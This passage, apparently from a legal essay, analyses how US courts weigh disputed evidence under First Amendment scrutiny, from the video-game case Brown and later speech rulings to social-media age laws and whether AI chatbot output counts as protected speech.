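Scientists wrote to the Court in support of both sides. Yee, by then a state senator, filed an amicus brief supporting California together with the California Psychological Association and the state chapter of the American Academy of Pediatrics. The brief included a statement that violent games make aggressive behaviour more likely and dull players' reactions to violence. Thirteen researchers from the United States, Germany and Japan wrote the statement, and another 102 endorsed it.

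On the industry's side, 82 people signed a brief that called the research behind the law "profoundly flawed". They claimed expertise in fields from psychiatry to criminology, and at least two owned or worked for video game companies.

Shortly before the ruling, in *Do Violent Video Games Harm Children?*, Sacks, Bushman and Anderson (2011) urged the justices to compare the two groups' credentials. They searched PsycINFO, a database of psychological literature, for each person's publications.

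| Peer-reviewed articles | Authors of the statement for California (13) | Authors and endorsers together (115) | Signatories for the industry (82) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one on violence or aggression | 100% | 60% | 17% |
| At least one original study on media violence | 100% | 37% | 13% |
| Average number on violence or aggression | 22.31 | 10.53 | 1.21 |
| Average number of original studies of media effects in top journals | 3.38 | 0.48 | 0.01 |

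Sacks and colleagues concluded that the industry's signatories were "relatively unqualified" to give an expert opinion and that the Court should reject their brief. The paper's most dramatic figure was that the statement's authors had published over 338 times as many media-effects articles per person in top journals. Sacks and colleagues got it by dividing 3.38 by 0.01, but 0.01 is a rounded average for 82 people who had published one such article between them. Without the rounding the ratio is about 277, and one more article on the industry's side would have halved it.

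The other rows are more reliable. About 69 of California's supporters had published on violence or aggression, compared with 14 of the industry's. But 63 per cent of California's supporters had no original study of media violence in the database.

Two of the three people making this comparison were parties to the scientific dispute. Anderson had helped write the statement for California, and Bushman had contributed to the brief. According to The Lantern, Ohio State University's student newspaper, all three had signed it. Bushman asked of the other side, "Are they really experts?" The three disclosed in a footnote that they disagreed with much of the industry-side brief. Their involvement includes having chosen what to count, which is a reason for caution, but it does not make the totals wrong, since anyone can repeat their search.

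They counted experience in studying violence, which is different from skill at finding flaws in such studies. A statistician who had never studied aggression would score zero. Researchers who doubt that games do harm also have less reason to spend a career on the subject, and if journals preferred positive results, doubters would have found it harder to publish. One would therefore expect some gap in publications whether or not California's scientists were right.

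Critics argued that the research itself was poor, regardless of who had published more of it. *Newbs Lose, Experts Win*, a law review article, reports that Ferguson accused researchers of overstating causation and ignoring contrary findings. After the ruling, he urged psychologists to learn from their mistakes and begin "scientific self-correction". He noted that the Supreme Court had found many flaws in the research and that recent reviews in scholarly journals had reached similar conclusions, according to the abstract in UCF's *Violent Video Games and the Supreme Court*. The subtitle of Ferguson (2018), *Violent Video Games, Sexist Video Games, and the Law*, is "Why Can't We Find Effects?", which implies that the main question is closed. Anderson and others disputed his criticisms.

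The reviews are a reason to take Ferguson seriously, but the ruling adds little, because five justices with no training in psychology have less authority on its methods than either group of signatories.

### The American Psychological Association's changing position

Breyer avoided choosing between groups like these by relying on professional associations. One of them, the American Psychological Association, resolved in 2005 that violent games increase aggressive behaviour, and has since revised that position twice.

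In 2013, while a task force was reviewing the evidence for the American Psychological Association, more than 200 scholars signed an open letter urging the association to abandon its earlier statements on media violence. Anyone who decided by counting signatures would have sided with California in 2010, when the count was 115 to 82, and with the sceptics in 2013.

The task force was not persuaded and reported in 2015 that violent games had a "consistent relation" with more aggression and less empathy, according to the association's announcement, printed in PsyPost's *Review confirms link between violent video games and aggression* (2015). It found insufficient evidence on whether the link extended to criminal violence or delinquency. Ferguson and two colleagues later had trouble reproducing the task force's meta-analysis. Some of the included studies did not appear to contain relevant data,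 and many other available studies were missing.

The APA's own media psychologists worried about how people used such findings. In Division 46's *Societal Violence and Video Games* (2017), they told journalists and policymakers that little scientific evidence connected violent games to real acts of violence.

The association revised its 2015 resolution in March 2020 because journalists and politicians had cited it as evidence that games cause violence, including mass shootings, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *APA reaffirms stance on video games and violent behaviour*. The association now said there was "insufficient scientific evidence to support a causal link" between violent games and violent behaviour. It kept its finding of a small link with milder aggression, such as yelling and pushing.

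Readers disagreed about whether the American Psychological Association's 2020 statement changed its position. GamesIndustry.biz called it a reaffirmation in its headline, while Technology Liberation Front's blog post *The APA's Welcome New Statement on Video Game Violence* (2020) welcomed it as a slow reversal. The blogger compared the new sentence about violence with an old one about aggression, but the association can believe both without contradiction. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2024) considers the 2020 statement reasonable when read carefully, but complains that such authoritative-sounding announcements can confuse the public.

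The association therefore never withdrew its claim of a link with aggression, which Breyer had relied on. But its later statements would have weakened the case for California, whose legislators had declared that violent games make minors more likely to behave violently. Breyer could not have known in 2011 that the association would later deny there was good evidence for this.

Professional bodies are still better guides than a list of signatures, because they can appoint reviewers and have to answer to members who disagree. But a judge should check exactly which harm a review covered and whose work it relied on. The 2005 resolution, for example, depended on Anderson's work.

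### *Chiles v. Salazar*

In 2026 the Supreme Court considered a Colorado law that had much broader professional support than California's. The 2019 law barred licensed counsellors from practising conversion therapy on minors, meaning any attempt to change their sexual orientation or gender identity. The American Psychological Association had found no empirical evidence that therapy in childhood can alter adult same-sex orientation. It also reported that people who had undergone conversion therapy described depression, self-hatred and suicidal thoughts.

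Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who treats clients only by talking with them, challenged the law as it applied to those conversations. Two lower courts ruled for Colorado. They reasoned that the law regulated professional conduct and affected speech only incidentally, so they applied rational-basis review.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to one in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Justice Neil Gorsuch held that the law discriminated by viewpoint, because Chiles could support a client's gay or transgender identity but could not help a client who wanted to change it. All five justices who remain from *Brown* joined his opinion. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to apply a stricter test. It did not decide whether the evidence of harm was good enough, though SCOTUSblog saw a strong hint that the ban would fail.

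Colorado had argued that a state may forbid substandard care even when the care consists of words. Gorsuch answered that medical consensus "is not static". In 1952 the American Psychiatric Association classed homosexuality as a mental disorder. He wrote that, on Colorado's reasoning, a state could probably have forbidden counsellors at that time to affirm their gay clients. He also cited *Buck v. Bell* as a warning about deferring to prevailing professional views. That 1927 decision allowed Virginia to sterilise a woman it considered "feeble-minded".

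Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who took Breyer's seat in 2022, dissented alone. She argued that standards of care always reflect what experts currently believe, and that legislators can change the law when experts change their minds. Colorado left counsellors free to defend conversion therapy in papers and speeches, where she thought the profession's debates belonged. She added that if a state bans a treatment most experts consider sound, a court has reason to suspect that the state's real aim is to suppress speech. This test would address Scalia's worry in *Brown* about legislators' motives without requiring a judge to settle the science.

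Gorsuch's examples show that a professional consensus can be badly wrong, but not that judges are more reliable. The Court itself decided *Buck v. Bell* by eight votes to one. Gorsuch's better argument is that a profession corrects its mistakes partly because some members depart from accepted views, so a law that punishes them may delay the correction. Jackson's reply only partly answers this, because therapists learn some of what they know by treating clients.

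Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Sotomayor, wrote separately that a law restricting what counsellors say without favouring one viewpoint would raise a harder question. The ruling also leaves open how much a consensus should count as evidence. Colorado had tried to use consensus to avoid a demanding test, while Breyer had relied on the associations to show that California passed such a test. Gorsuch did not rule out Breyer's approach, although his remarks make it harder.

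Commentators disagreed about the conversion therapy ruling. Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* argued that it greatly reduced the power of professions and governments to limit what practitioners say. Bloomberg Government's *Doctors Can't Be Made to Check Their Judgment at Exam Room Door* accepted that some professionals might now say dangerous things, but argued that letting rulers decide what is true is more dangerous.

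Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Chiles v. Salazar* makes the more serious accusation that the justices follow the outcome they prefer rather than the evidence. It infers this from a comparison with *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025), in which the Court let Tennessee ban certain gender-related treatments for minors although most medical opinion supported the treatments. But Tennessee had restricted drugs rather than speech, so the justices resolved doubts about the evidence in the state's favour. In the *Chiles* case, which concerned speech, they required a test under which doubts count against the state. The burden of proof can explain both results, though the justices may also have preferred them.

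### Why counting experts misleads

A large number of experts is impressive only if they reached their opinions independently. Suppose each of 115 experts has a 60 per cent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. If they judge it independently, the majority will be right more than 98 per cent of the time. If they all rely on one meta-analysis that has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the group is no more reliable than a single member. The scientists in *Brown* were between these two cases, and so are AI researchers who sign open letters after reading the same few papers.

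A judge can use credentials to decide which experts are worth hearing, but an expert's answers to specific questions are more useful. Scalia's opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court cites neither group of scientists. It relies instead on what Anderson said about television and cartoons when lawyers questioned him in a similar case. A trial in *Brown* might have let lawyers question other researchers in the same way.

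## When the Court accepts a prediction instead of proof

A court can also order the two sides to gather more evidence. The Supreme Court did this in *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC*, the case California cited for its right to make a predictive judgment. Scalia set *Turner* aside in *Brown* because it applied only intermediate scrutiny. His reasoning suggests that a prediction can never satisfy strict scrutiny, but the Court's other decisions don't consistently support that rule.

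### What Congress had to show in *Turner*

Cable companies compete with local broadcast stations for viewers and advertising, but the stations need cable to reach cable subscribers. Federal rules long required cable systems to carry local stations, until an appeals court struck down the rules in 1985 and a revised version in 1987. Congress feared that cable companies would drop many stations, which would then lose advertising and cut back or close. This would hurt the 40 per cent of households that still relied on an antenna, so in 1992 it required most cable systems to reserve up to a third of their channels for local commercial stations.

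When the case first reached the Supreme Court in 1994, a majority held that the requirement was content-neutral. On the evidence, Justice Kennedy wrote for four justices that legislators must often forecast events for which "complete empirical support may be unavailable", so a court should ask only whether Congress had drawn reasonable inferences from substantial evidence.

The government at first failed even this test. It had not shown that any station had gone bankrupt or reduced its broadcasts because a cable system had dropped it, and nobody knew how much cable programming the stations would displace. The Supreme Court sent the case back, and the trial court oversaw another 18 months of fact-finding.

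The new record ran to tens of thousands of pages. In a 1988 survey by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, 280 of the 912 stations that replied said that cable systems had dropped or refused to carry them. The record also showed that the law put little burden on cable companies, since nearly 95 per cent of cable systems had not needed to drop any programming to comply.

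In *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1997), five of the nine Supreme Court justices deferred to Congress on both the harm and the remedy, reasoning that courts would otherwise take over the legislature's authority to make predictions when it sets national policy. Justice Kennedy wrote that the Court had to decide only whether Congress's conclusion was reasonable and supported by substantial evidence, not whether it was correct.

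Congress's prediction was easier to check than California's. Cable systems had operated for several years without the old rules, so researchers could count the stations that those systems dropped. Courts had blocked laws like California's elsewhere, so nobody could compare children's behavior before and after a ban.

Scalia had opposed the *Turner* rule from the start. He joined O'Connor's (1997) dissent, which argued that the majority had used too lenient a test and then misapplied it. Breyer helped establish the rule by casting the fifth vote for the government, and he tried to extend it in *Brown*, where Scalia confined it.

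California might still have lost under *Turner*'s rule. Callahan had quoted the rule in the Ninth Circuit and still found the state's evidence inadequate. The research Breyer cited makes a fairly good case that legislators could reasonably infer some effect on aggression, but a weaker case for singling out games.

### Elections and judges

The clearest examples of laws surviving strict scrutiny on the basis of a prediction come from elections. Tennessee bars campaigning within 100 feet of the entrance to a polling place. Mary Rebecca Freeman, the treasurer of a city council campaign in Nashville, challenged the law, and the Supreme Court upheld it in *Burson v. Freeman* (1992). Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for four justices, applied strict scrutiny because the law was content-based, restricting only political messages, and found that it passed.

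Blackmun relied mostly on history. In the nineteenth century, American parties printed their own ballots, often in distinctive colours, so onlookers could see how a person voted, which let party workers bribe or threaten voters. States responded with secret official ballots and restricted areas around the polls. By 1992 all fifty had such areas. Blackmun concluded that "a long history, a substantial consensus, and simple common sense" showed that some restricted area was necessary.

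In Burson v. Freeman, Justice Blackmun did not require Tennessee to prove that banning campaigning within 100 feet of a polling place prevented more intimidation than banning it within 25 feet, the distance the state's own supreme court had suggested. Voters take about 15 seconds to walk the extra 75 feet. He reasoned that fraud and intimidation succeed because they are hard to detect, so a state cannot easily measure how much of either its law prevents. Measurement is harder still because every state restricts campaigning near the polls, so there is no state without a restricted area to compare with the rest.

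Justice John Paul Stevens objected in dissent that Blackmun had mistaken "the traditional for the indispensable". The criticism is fair, because a law can survive for a century after the problem it addressed has gone. Blackmun limited the relaxed burden of proof to speech that threatens to interfere with the act of voting. Scalia also voted for Tennessee, but for a different reason. He thought the area around a polling place had never been a traditional place for public speech, so the law needed only to be reasonable and neutral between viewpoints.

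Four years after *Brown*, the Court again accepted common sense in place of proof in *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015). Florida elects its trial judges but forbids candidates from personally asking for campaign money. Lanell Williams-Yulee, a candidate in the Tampa area, signed a letter asking for contributions, and the state reprimanded her. The Court held, five to four, that the rule survived strict scrutiny because it protected public confidence in judges.

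Roberts, who wrote the opinion, admitted that this confidence does not "lend itself to proof by documentary record". He relied instead on the intuition that people will doubt a judge who has asked one side's lawyer for money. Thirty of the 39 states that elect judges had similar rules, and Florida had tightened its own system after corruption scandals in the 1970s led four of its supreme court justices to resign.

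Roberts was also more forgiving about gaps in the law than Scalia had been. A Florida candidate could have a campaign committee ask for money, find out who gave it, and write the donors thank-you notes. Roberts answered that a state need not address a whole problem at once. Scalia dissented, saying that nobody had produced the slightest evidence that the ban would improve trust in judges. Three of the justices who had joined his opinion in *Brown* (Ginsburg, Sotomayor and Kagan) voted for Florida, although Ginsburg did not think strict scrutiny was the right test.

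### Support for terrorist groups

*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) concerned a much heavier restriction. Federal law makes it a crime to give "material support", including training and expert advice, to a foreign organisation that the government has designated as terrorist. The Humanitarian Law Project wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, a militant group in Turkey, how to resolve disputes peacefully under international law and petition the United Nations. The Court ruled six to three that the government could prosecute such teaching.

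Roberts held that the law restricted speech because of its content and therefore needed more demanding scrutiny than the intermediate test. But he did not require proof that lessons in international law had ever contributed to an attack. Congress had found that designated groups are so tainted by criminal conduct that any contribution to them furthers that conduct, and a State Department official had sworn that the groups do not separate their peaceful work from their violence. Roberts added possible harms of his own, such as a group using negotiations to gain time before its next attack. He wrote that conclusions about national security must often rest on "informed judgment rather than concrete evidence".

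Breyer wrote the dissent in *Holder*. He wanted evidence that this particular teaching would help terrorists, and found the government's theories too general and speculative. Scalia joined Roberts's majority opinion. Breyer and Scalia reversed roles a year later in *Brown*, where Breyer cited *Holder* in favour of deference and Scalia demanded proof.

Each man's positions in the two cases can be at least partly reconciled. Breyer thought the terrorism law made it a crime to teach people peaceful political methods, which burdens speech much more than having to ask a parent to buy a game. Under his proportionality test, the evidence required depends on that burden. Scalia could say that judges know less about foreign militants than about children's entertainment, and that the government may have to act on secret or incomplete information. That distinction is reasonable, but it has nothing to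 do with the formal level of scrutiny.

### *Alvarez* and the direct causal link

In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Court returned to the demand for evidence it had made in *Brown*. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely told a public meeting that he had received the Medal of Honor, the highest American military decoration. A federal law made such lies a crime even if the liar gained nothing by them. The government argued that false claims reduced the medal's value for those who had earned it.

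Kennedy, writing for himself, Roberts, Ginsburg and Sotomayor, accepted that the government had a compelling interest in protecting the medal. But he required "a direct causal link between the restriction imposed and the injury to be prevented", citing *Brown*. The government had no evidence that lies like Alvarez's lowered the public's opinion of medals. It also hadn't shown why exposing the lie would not be enough. The press had reported Alvarez's claim, and people had ridiculed him online.

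In *Alvarez*, Kennedy made such a link a general requirement, which Scalia had not done in *Brown*, and applied it to the remedy as well as the harm. Calvert, who accuses Judge Clay of ignoring this requirement in the Ohio social media case, therefore has better support in *Alvarez* than in *Brown*. That support is limited, because Kennedy wrote for only four justices. Breyer and Kagan agreed that the law was invalid, but they applied intermediate scrutiny and thought Congress could pass a narrower version. Congress did so in 2013, with a law that covers only people who lie about medals to obtain money or some other tangible benefit. Scalia dissented in *Alvarez* because he thought lies about medals had no First Amendment protection of their own.

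*Alvarez* is hard to reconcile with *Williams-Yulee*. In both cases, the government wanted to protect the public's opinion of an institution but had no data showing that the speech damaged it. Roberts voted for the speaker in *Alvarez* (2012) and for the state in *Williams-Yulee* (2015). One difference is that ridicule had worked against Alvarez, whereas it is less clear what would restore trust in a judge who had already taken campaign money. Judges also have direct experience of courts and elections, so they may find a prediction about those obvious but ask for proof of a similar prediction about medals or games.

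These cases show that strict scrutiny does not always require proof of causation. But the exceptions concern voting, judicial integrity and national security, where governments have long set rules or have information that courts lack. A state that restricts children's entertainment cannot easily claim a similar history or better information than the courts.

### Swearing on television

Scalia had himself excused a lack of studies about children two years before *Brown*. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), broadcasters challenged a new policy that let the FCC punish even a single swear word on daytime or evening television. Cher and Nicole Richie had each sworn during live awards shows. According to SCOTUSblog's *FCC v. Fox Television Stations*, the issue was whether the agency had adequately explained its change of policy or had acted arbitrarily. Scalia wrote the five-to-four majority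 opinion upholding the policy.

The broadcasters wanted evidence that an occasional expletive harms children. Scalia answered that nobody could run the necessary experiment, which would expose some children to indecent broadcasts for years and shield others from all indecency. He thought it was enough to know that children copy behaviour that adults present as normal. He distinguished between faulting an agency for not collecting data it could easily get and insisting on "obtaining the unobtainable". Brooks Pierce's *Analysis of U.S. Supreme Court Decision Upholding FCC's Prohibition of Fleeting Expletives* also quotes him rejecting the broadcasters' attempt to use an older indecency case to require empirical evidence of harm.

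Breyer again took the opposite side. As Next TV's *Supreme Court Backs Government's Call On Fleeting Expletives* recounts, he criticised the FCC for saying nothing about how the policy would affect live local coverage, such as council meetings and school sports. The agency also predicted that broadcasters would air more swearing if each isolated word went unpunished, which Scalia thought was a matter of logic. Breyer pointed out that broadcasters had not done so in the 25 years before the policy changed.

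*Social Science, Media Effects & The Supreme Court*, a law review article, finds an "apparent inconsistency" between Scalia's opinions in *Fox* and *Brown*. It suggests that *Brown* may have demanded too much of social science. It also blames some of the research. It urges communication scientists to stop doing studies that do not generalise to the real world, and to tell legislators and judges plainly when research cannot settle a question.

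Scalia has a good reply, because *Fox* was about whether an agency had given rational reasons, and under that standard a lack of evidence does not automatically count against the government. Dorf (2009), in *The Supreme Court Upholds the FCC's Policy on "Fleeting Expletives"*, explains that the case did not directly present the First Amendment issue, although Ginsburg and Breyer thought that issue should have influenced the result. When the dispute returned in 2012, the Court again avoided the issue and set aside the penalties because the FCC had not given the broadcasters fair notice.

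Broadcasting also has weaker constitutional protection than games. So Scalia could accept missing evidence in *Fox* and still consistently hold that it defeated the law in *Brown*, because a different side bore the risk of uncertainty in each case.

However, the reply does not address Scalia's factual claim in *Fox* that children copy what they see treated as normal. A change in the legal test does not make a claim about human behaviour more or less likely to be true. Scalia's claim is close to Breyer's common-sense argument that a game which rewards violence may teach it. Scalia could have accepted this as some evidence in *Brown* and still found it insufficient. When Alito warned that the evidence might be unobtainable, Scalia could also have admitted that the best experiment on violent games is just as impossible as the one on swearing.

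### TikTok and age checks

Two decisions in 2025 show how much depends on the level of scrutiny. In *TikTok v. Garland*, the Supreme Court upheld a law that would ban the video app in the United States unless ByteDance, its Chinese parent company, gave up control. Congress's stated reasons were that China might make ByteDance hand over data about American users, or might secretly influence which videos they saw.

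The second reason is about the content of speech and could have led to strict scrutiny, but the justices relied on the first. They assumed that the First Amendment applied, treated the law as content-neutral, and used intermediate scrutiny. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand the data. The justices answered with *Turner*'s rule that Congress may draw reasonable inferences from substantial evidence. Chinese law can require companies to assist the intelligence services, and China had spent years collecting data about Americans. Citing *Holder*, the justices also did not require the government to show that China had already obtained data through TikTok.

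No justice dissented. Justice Gorsuch had serious doubts that the law was content-neutral, but thought it would survive strict scrutiny anyway. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., had assumed that strict scrutiny applied and also upheld the law. Gorsuch and the appeals court both relied on national security, as Roberts had in *Holder*.

The TikTok law needed less proof than California's Act in *Brown*, which is awkward because it burdened speech more. It threatened to close a platform with 170 million American users, including adults, because of something China might do. California's Act still let adults buy any game and give it to a child. The TikTok law needed less proof because Congress's reason for it was unrelated to what anyone said. A defender of the tests would answer that they are meant to catch governments that dislike an idea, and a government worried about stolen data is less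 likely to be hiding that motive.

*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, decided in June 2025, concerned a Texas law requiring age checks on websites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. The appeals court had applied rational-basis review, as in *Ginsberg*. Justice Thomas, writing for the Court, thought this too lenient because the checks also burden adults, who have a right to see the material. But he thought strict scrutiny would endanger even the ordinary requirement to show identification when buying such material in a shop, so he applied intermediate scrutiny.

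That choice left Texas with little to prove about harm. The websites accepted that the state had an important interest, and KAXE's *Supreme Court allows Mississippi social media law to go into effect* (2025) reports Thomas's view that it is important to shield "children from sexually explicit content". The evidence he discussed was mainly about technology, including how smartphones had made such material far easier for teenagers to find than when the Court considered earlier internet laws. Texas also did not have to show that filtering software would work less well than age checks. In *Playboy*, by contrast, the government lost because it could not show that a milder remedy would fail. Kagan, dissenting in *Paxton*, would have applied strict scrutiny, though she thought the law might well pass it.

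Thomas's opinion also bears on how often a prediction can satisfy strict scrutiny. He wrote that *Holder* was the only case in which the Court had held that a law triggered that test under the First Amendment and passed it, and he called the case unusual because of its deference on national security. His count omits *Burson* and *Williams-Yulee*, in each of which one of the justices needed for a majority thought strict scrutiny was the wrong test. If the current Court shares Thomas's view, these election cases are weaker precedents for other laws than their results suggest.

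### How *Brown* divides courts on social media

The same questions now arise in lawsuits over children's use of social media. Louisiana required large platforms to verify ages and get a parent's consent before a minor could hold an account. In *NetChoice v. Murrill* (2025), Judge John deGravelles of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Louisiana blocked the state from enforcing the law against ten companies, including Meta and YouTube. He noted that eight other federal trial courts had issued orders against similar laws in the previous two years.

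According to Bloomberg Law's *Louisiana Social Media Age Gate Law Hit by Permanent Injunction* (2025), deGravelles ruled that even if social media harms minors, the state had not drawn its law narrowly enough, so the evidence of harm did not decide the case. This reasoning follows the part of *Brown* about poor fit, and it lets a judge avoid choosing between experts. Louisiana appealed, and NetChoice (2026), the industry group that brought the case, has defended the ruling in the Fifth Circuit.

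In *NetChoice v. Yost*, by contrast, Clay thought Ohio had met strict scrutiny with stronger evidence than California's. He and Ritz agreed the law was content-based. The law lists a site's subject matter, its music and the presence of child celebrities among the signs that children are likely to use the site, and exempts comment sections on established news sites. Clay cited *Williams-Yulee* to show that a content-based law can survive strict scrutiny.

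The evidence before the Sixth Circuit was mixed. One study followed 6,595 American adolescents and adjusted for their earlier mental health. Those who spent more than three hours a day on social media had twice the risk of poor mental health, including symptoms of depression and anxiety. In a randomised experiment, young and older adults who left a platform for four weeks felt better, and the improvement was about 25 to 40 per cent as large as that from treatments such as therapy. But according to another study that Ohio itself submitted, meta-analyses had found only "small or negligible" links with well-being, and experiments had produced inconsistent results.

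This evidence is better than California's in one respect, because the outcomes include depression rather than loud noises. But the record still conflicts, which would count against a state under Scalia's rule. Clay, citing the 1994 *Turner* decision, added that attacks on Ohio's evidence created at most a factual dispute. In *Turner*, however, the justices responded to such a dispute by ordering more fact-finding, while the Sixth Circuit ordered judgment for Ohio. The parties had agreed to do without discovery or expert testimony, so the court had little prospect of a fuller record, but under strict scrutiny the missing evidence should have counted against the state.

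Batchelder made a better argument for leniency. She noted the Surgeon General's warning that researchers lack access to the companies' data, which makes the full effects of social media hard to measure. If a state bears the whole risk of uncertainty, a company can benefit from keeping its data private. A court could address this more directly by ordering the company to disclose the data during the lawsuit.

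Ritz, dissenting, focused on the fit, as deGravelles had. An Ohio parent needs to consent only once, and the child can then use the site without further supervision. Ritz did not see how this would prevent lost sleep, bullying or addiction. Clay answered that parents who know about an account will supervise it better. That is plausible, but Clay cited no study showing that a consent form has this effect, and *Alvarez* would require a link between the remedy and the harm.

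Ritz also wrote that the *Brown* majority assumed violent games were a serious social problem and struck down the law anyway. This overstates what Scalia conceded. He said a state could legitimately address such a problem, but held that California had not proved it existed.

Other courts have decided similar cases without reaching the question of proof. The Eleventh Circuit let Florida enforce its law while a lawsuit continues because it expected the law to pass intermediate scrutiny. In October 2026 the same court ruled for Georgia because NetChoice had brought a facial challenge without showing the full range of sites the law covers, according to Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026). NetChoice had not even listed all of its own members that the law affects. In Louisiana, NetChoice avoided this problem by also challenging that state's law as applied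 to named companies.

The judges who decided *Yost* have not settled the matter within the Sixth Circuit. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Skrmetti* (2026), the same panel told a trial judge to reconsider whether to block Tennessee's parental-consent law. The majority, Batchelder and Ritz, did not rule on whether the law is constitutional.

The Supreme Court has not resolved the division either. In August 2025 it let Mississippi enforce a similar law during a lawsuit. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional but did not think the Court should block it at that stage, as Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Allows Social Media Age Check Law for Now* (2025) reported. In July 2026 the justices let Texas enforce a law requiring parental consent before anyone under 18 downloads most apps. They gave no reasons, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict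 minors' access to app stores* (2026), so the order does not show how they would treat the evidence.

The justices may get a chance to explain in *Yost* if NetChoice files its planned petition. The Sixth Circuit refused in August 2026 to reconsider its decision (MediaPost's *Court Refuses To Reconsider Ohio Parental Consent Law* (2026)), but later that month it temporarily kept Ohio from enforcing the law.

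The table lists these cases in order of decision, with the evidence that mattered most to the result.

| Case | Level of scrutiny | Kind of evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Burson* (1992) | Strict, for four justices | History, practice in all fifty states, common sense | Law upheld |
| *Turner* (1997) | Intermediate | Surveys and industry records supporting a forecast | Law upheld |
| *Fox* (2009) | No First Amendment test; review of the agency's reasoning | Common-sense belief that children copy what they see | Policy upheld |
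| *Holder* (2010) | Stricter than intermediate; Thomas later called it strict | Informed judgment of Congress and the State Department | Law upheld |
| *Brown* (2011) | Strict | Disputed psychological studies | Law struck down |
| *Alvarez* (2012) | "Exacting" for four justices, intermediate for two | No evidence that lies devalued the medal | Law struck down |
| *Williams-Yulee* (2015) | Strict | Common sense and practice in 30 states | Rule upheld |
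| *TikTok* (2025) | Intermediate | Forecast based on Chinese law and past data collection | Law upheld |
| *Paxton* (2025) | Intermediate | Undisputed interest in protecting children; facts about their internet access | Law upheld |
| *Murrill* (2025) | Strict | Harm assumed for argument's sake; law too broad | Law blocked for ten companies |
| *Yost* (2026) | Strict for two of three judges | Surgeon General's advisory and mostly correlational studies | Law upheld, but on hold in August 2026 |

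## Which AI laws would have to meet Brown's demand for proof

An AI law would have to meet *Brown*'s demand for proof if it restricted protected speech because of its content. California's Act did so, and Scalia therefore made the state bear the risk of uncertainty. A law that does not restrict speech, or restricts it for reasons unrelated to its content, faces a milder test, and a court may accept a reasonable prediction of harm, as in *Turner*. A cap on a data centre's electricity use, for instance, needs only a rational basis. A law that forbade chatbots to criticise the governor would almost certainly fail. Most proposed safety rules fall between these two examples, and their survival in court often depends on whether the words a model produces are anybody's speech.

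### Whether AI output is speech

Video games were an easy case on this point. Scalia wrote that they communicate ideas, as books and films do. A designer had also chosen what each game would show. Nobody chooses the words of a chatbot's answer in the same way, and legal scholars disagree about whose speech the answer is. Salib's *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) lists several candidates. Toni Massaro and Helen Norton think existing law does not rule out rights for a sufficiently complex AI system itself. Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo treat the output as the programmers' speech, and Cass Sunstein treats it as the user's.

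Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment generally protects what AI programs produce. They accept that the programs have no constitutional rights, but argue that the companies that create them and the people who use them do. The essay puts more weight on the users, because the First Amendment protects people who want to read or hear something as well as people who want to say it. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a card before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the rights of the recipients, not those of the foreign senders. A state that forbids a chatbot to answer a question likewise keeps the answer from someone who asked for it. Many users also turn the answer into speech of their own, such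 as a letter or a campaign leaflet.

This argument is weakest on how much protection the listener gets. If people have a right to hear something, the state needs a reason to block it, but that reason doesn't necessarily have to survive strict scrutiny. The law in *Lamont* singled out political propaganda, so the case is little help with a rule against explaining how to grow a dangerous virus.

Salib concludes that AI output is nobody's protected speech by ruling out each possible speaker. The AI system has no speech rights, because the Constitution protects only the speech of people under American jurisdiction. The developer is not speaking, because a chatbot is built to say almost anything, including things its developer has never thought of or would reject. No person writes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, and nobody can reliably predict the answers from them.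 Salib compares the developer to a parent, whose child's remarks are not the parent's speech. The answers are not the user's speech either, because users ask a chatbot questions to get something they have not already thought of. A corporation has speech rights only through the people who make it up, so if none of them has spoken, neither has the company.

That leaves AI output as something people listen to or a tool they use for writing. Courts protect both activities, but Salib says they review indirect burdens on them under intermediate scrutiny or a more lenient standard. Salib, who advised the Center for AI Safety on law and policy, wants legislators to have this room to regulate. He warns that the safety laws most likely to prevent a catastrophe would be hard to defend in court if output were fully protected.

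His account of developers is too simple in one respect, because companies train their models to refuse some requests and to handle disputed subjects in a certain way. An AI company could argue that these choices are expressive, like the choices platforms make when they arrange posts, which Kagan recognised as expressive in *Moody*. In the same case, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether anyone makes an expressive choice when a platform lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful, but she left the question open.

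Salib's argument is weaker on listeners' rights. A lenient test makes sense for a law that burdens listening by accident, but not for one that bans an AI's answer because of the idea in it, because legislators can be just as hostile to an idea when a machine produced the words.

So the choice of theory probably makes no difference to a law against chatbots that praise socialism, which should fail either way. It matters a good deal for a law against chatbots that explain how to make nerve gas. On the rulings so far, the likely tests are roughly these:

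| Type of law | Likely test | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on ideas in a model's answers | Strict | An actual problem, proved as in *Brown* |
| Ban on dangerous technical help | Intermediate if output is only a tool; stricter if it is protected speech | At least substantial evidence of the danger |
| Limits on releasing weights | Intermediate at most | Substantial evidence of what the model can do |
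| Government approval before release | Procedural rules for licensing, if output is speech | Grounds for refusing a particular model |
| Secrecy orders for AI research | At least as hard as strict | Direct, immediate and irreparable danger |
| Required publication of facts | Intermediate or easier | A substantial interest that the facts serve |
| Required publication of forecasts or opinions | Possibly strict | A compelling interest and no milder remedy |

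### Limits on what a model may say

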